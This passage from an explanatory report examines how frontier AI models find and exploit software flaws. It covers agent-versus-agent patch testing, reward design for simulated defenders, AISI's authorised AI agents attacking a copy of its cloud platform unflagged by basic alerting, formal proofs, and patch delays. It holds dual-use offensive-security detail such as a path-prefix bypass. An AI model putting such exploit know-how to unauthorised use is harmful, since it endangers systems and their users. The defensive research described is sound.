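Recorded high-severity and critical vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations also rose sharply, to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may partly reflect more searching, because Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in model use to organisations that were securing their software. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic presented as examples of Mythos Preview's skill. But recognising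 a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole program, so AISLE's result is weak evidence that those models could have found the flaws themselves.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models already were too. It thinks Mythos Preview's clearer advantages are raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. It attributes the lower false-alarm rate partly to exploit development, because a model that can write a working exploit can use it to confirm a suspected flaw. If so, getting better at exploit development, which is a checkable task, also gives the model a way to check the flaws it finds.

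The data can't support the claim that AI improved faster at exploitation than at finding vulnerabilities because exploits have the better check. Epoch AI found no benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in source code that still left the best models much room to improve. The closest alternative was Anthropic's private test on OSS-Fuzz projects, which also measures exploitation. In that test, Mythos 5 caused a crash in 80% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. Because a check makes a skill easier to measure as well as easier to train, some of the apparent advantage of checkable skills may exist only because researchers can see progress in them more clearly.

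To compare how well an older and a newer model discover vulnerabilities, researchers would give both the same unfamiliar code, agent software and budget, then count the confirmed vulnerabilities and the hours people spent rejecting false ones. Epoch AI found no public test of this kind.

Finding out whether checks cause the growth would take a different experiment, in which a developer trains three copies of one model with equal computing power. One copy would train on checked hacking tasks, another on checked programming tasks and the third on text alone. All three would then attempt exploitation, evasion and planning. The closest published studies train models on flags, but they use small models and don't test whether this training also improves the judgement an intruder needs.

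## Whether the same checks serve defenders

A working exploit is as useful a check for a defender as it is for an attacker. It confirms that a flaw is real, whoever found it and whatever they plan to do with it. But finding flaws is only part of a defender's job, and most of the rest is harder to check:

| Defender's task | What a program can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Whether an input causes a crash or an exploit works | How much the flaw matters |
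| Fixing a flaw | Whether the known attack fails and the existing tests pass | Whether another form of the attack still works |
| Spotting an intruder | Whether the defender caught a simulated attack | Whether anyone is inside the real network |
| Proving a kind of flaw absent | Every step of the proof | Whether the proof covers what matters |
| Installing a fix | Whether the new version is running | Whether it will disrupt the business |

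### Three tests for a patch

A patch has to stop the known attack, leave the rest of the program working and close the flaw in all its forms. Developers can rerun the known attack, and the project's existing tests catch some of the damage a patch might do elsewhere. In an example from *PATCHEVAL* (2025), an AI-written patch stopped an attack on a login system, but the tests caught that it also disrupted ordinary logins. No ready-made test checks whether a patch stops attacks on the same flaw that nobody has tried yet.

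*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that failed in this last way. The library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a chosen folder, and a malicious archive could make it write files somewhere else. In 2016 the developers added a rule that a file's full path must begin with the folder's path. If the folder is /work/target, the rule blocks a file that would be written to /work/secrets, and ordinary archives still unpack normally. But it allows a file that would be written to /work/target_old, because that path also begins with /work/target. The developers closed the gap more than nine years later by requiring a slash after the folder's name.

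Iranmanesh and colleagues built a system that looks for such gaps by attacking its own patches. One AI agent writes an exploit, a second patches the program until the exploit fails, and the first agent then looks for another way to exploit the same flaw. They tested the system on 101 known flaws. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already stopped the original exploit. The finished patches blocked 84.7% of a separate set of attacks, compared with 78.1% for patches that Claude Code wrote in a single pass.

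An exploit can prove that a patch is incomplete, but a failed search for one doesn't prove that the patch is complete. Attackers can also run this kind of search on a newly published patch, and they need only one success.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, used a stricter test. For 112 past bugs, they ran AI-written patches against the tests that the original developers had added with their own fixes:

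| Model | Stops the known attack | Passes the older tests | Passes the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Whether the models improved more at stopping the known attack or at passing the developers' tests depends on the measure. The score on the developers' tests rose by 16.9 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for stopping the known attack. But failures to stop the known attack fell by 56%, while failures on the developers' tests fell by 30%. Le and colleagues say the models improved much more slowly on the developers' tests, which fits only the second measure. The figures therefore only mildly support the idea that AI improves faster where checks are easier.

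A patch can also fail the developers' tests without leaving a security hole. One patch for the programming language PHP stopped a crash by rejecting mixtures of numbers and text that PHP is supposed to accept.

Other patches pass every functional test but leave the program exploitable, as 33 of 319 AI-written patches did in *Why LLMs Fail* (2026). This happened most often with permission flaws, which rarely cause a crash. People make such mistakes too. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites an estimate that 7% of security patches don't fully fix the flaw and another 5% introduce a new one.

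Human reviewers can catch many bad patches, but they are too slow for training. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) puts review time at 16 minutes per patch, so reviewing 1,000 attempts for one training step would take about 267 hours.

### Learning to spot an intruder

A working company cannot check its intrusion detection with certainty, because nobody has a complete list of the real intrusions. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study in which security analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, only 0.01% of them from real attacks, which is two or three a day at the lower figure.

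If an AI agent sorts those 24,000 alerts, recognises 99% of the real ones and wrongly escalates 1% of the rest, it will escalate about 240 false alarms along with the two or three real alerts. Only about 1% of the alerts it escalates will be real. Unless someone investigates the alerts it dismisses, nobody will learn which of those were real.

Trainers can avoid this problem by using a simulated network, where the software records which machines the attacker controls. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared ways of rewarding a defender in two such simulators. Simple rewards gave the defender a point whenever the attacker controlled no machines, deducted one when the attacker controlled all of them, or did both. Detailed rewards deducted a point for every captured machine, and one version also deducted points for defensive actions.

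On the simpler simulator, a chain of 2 to 50 machines, the best defenders came from the reward that both gave points for a clean network and punished total defeat, and the worst came from the reward that only punished total defeat. The detailed rewards came in between, and training with them was much less stable. Bates and colleagues conclude that a simple reward works well if it matches the goal and the agent encounters it often. Defence may be easier to train than attack in this respect, because a defender can earn a point at every step by keeping the network clean, while an attacker usually has to complete a long chain of steps before earning anything.

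But these defenders had help that real ones lack. On the chain of machines, the attacker followed a fixed strategy, and the defenders could see which machines it had captured, which is what companies use detection systems to try to learn.

Prinos and Brush tried a more realistic test ground: eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a leading commercial endpoint detection product. An AI agent chose the product's settings, an automated attacker tested the network, and the agent saw the results before choosing again. (Both researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the attacking software.)

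The product made these results hard to interpret. It takes some defensive actions on its own, so the researchers could not easily tell whether the agent's settings or the product had stopped an attack. In early trials, old alerts also built up until the product began locking accounts and isolating machines, and several attacks in a row produced almost no data. The researchers had to clear the alerts after every experiment.

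Feedback was also slow, since each attack took one to two hours. It would be even slower in a real company. Microsoft advises customers to start new rules in a mode that only records what they would block, and to watch for false alarms for 30 days.

### AISI's search of its own cloud

A defender can get clearer feedback by attacking its own systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for mistakes in the set-up of the institute's research platform. AISI used a separate copy of the platform with no real data in it, and assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access. It tried three methods:

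- A coding agent read the source code and reported possible flaws.
- An agent worked on its own inside the copy, trying to reach information that a researcher should not see.
- A security researcher directed a model and approved each action.

Having the model read the source code was the easiest method to start, and it produced the most reports of serious flaws. But many of the flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. This method took the most human time because AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports.

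Both other methods found a real mistake in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could exploit it in five steps to reach other people's data, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150. The results fit the argument about checks, because an agent that can try an attack learns whether it works, while somebody has to judge a written report. But this was a single trial on one platform, and AISI does not say how many real flaws each method found.

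AISI's basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials.

### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification gives defenders a much stronger check. Somebody writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must always or never do. A mathematical proof shows that the program meets the specification for every allowed input, and a small piece of software checks each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model must try again.

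A fuzzer that tried a thousand inputs a second would need about 585 million years to try every possible eight-byte input. A proof can cover them all. Proofs therefore favour defenders, because a defender needs every input to be safe, while an attacker needs only one unsafe input.

The main obstacle to formal verification used to be the labor it required. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz.

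Anthropic's work on no-crash proofs with Claude started from existing fuzzing harnesses. Each proof shows that a test program will finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed them. They total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

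The proofs leave a lot uncovered:

- They apply only to code that the 239 harnesses reach.
- They assume a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory.
- They cover programs compiled for RISC-V, a chip design that few PCs or servers use.
- They rely on a mathematical model of Linux, which could contain mistakes.
- They don't rule out flaws that cause no crash, such as a missing permission check.

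Some of these gaps may close soon. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a program on x86, the processor design that most PCs and servers use.

Software underneath the proved code can also contain errors. A post on kirancodes.me describes more than 105 million fuzzing runs on a compression library with a proof of correctness. The runs found no memory flaws in the proved code but found one in the runtime, the supporting software that the library needs to run.

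A more basic limit is the specification, the statement of what a proof must show. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the bottleneck. A checker can confirm that a bank's website follows the bank's access rules, but somebody still has to decide whether those rules are right.

### From a patch to a protected computer

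A flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and the people who run the software install it. Anthropic said in May 2026 that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. Companies that used Claude to fix their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for overloaded volunteers.

Every organisation that uses the software then has to find out whether it is affected, test the new version and choose a time to install it. AI can help with the testing, but a hospital or a bank may still have to wait for a quiet night to restart a critical system.

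These delays do more harm when attackers are faster, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose a million servers run a vulnerable program, and each week operators install the fix on half of those still vulnerable. If attackers need four weeks to turn the fix into an exploit, about 62,500 servers will still be vulnerable when they finish. If AI cuts that time to one day, about 906,000 will be.

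### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, which about 70% of websites use, became a public test of this process. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but they went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security company Calif used AI to help develop working exploits, and reported them to the foundation that maintains PHP. The earlier lack of an exploit had been poor evidence that the bugs were harmless.

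*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to October 17, four days before PHP released its patches. Mass activity began shortly after the release, and many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed.

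Whittaker says that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacks. But on October 26, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another flaw that would not get an emergency patch.

An update installed in a hurry, without proper testing, can break a working system and cause an outage. An organisation has to weigh that risk against the risk of an attack, often before it knows how large either is.

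### Who gains now, and who gains later

Anthropic expects a dangerous period while AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, followed by a safer one in which developers catch most bugs before release. The short-term worry is well founded because attackers can use a new exploit at once, while defenders have to wait for every step of the repair. But defenders can already search their own source code before anyone else sees it, and some got access to Mythos Preview months before the public could use a comparable model.

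Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that, in the long run, AI could let developers prove that flaws are absent instead of racing to patch them. Galois specialises in formal methods, so it would benefit from this change. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is more cautious. It considers small, widely used programs of under 200,000 lines the lower-risk place to start, and recommends other protections for larger programs and for work with shorter deadlines.

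The optimistic case is strongest for new software with active developers and automatic updates. It is much weaker for an old router or factory controller that nobody updates, because attackers can keep trying better AI on the same code. Proofs about code would also do little to stop attackers from deceiving people by phone or using stolen passwords, and they could use these methods more often if exploits became harder to find.
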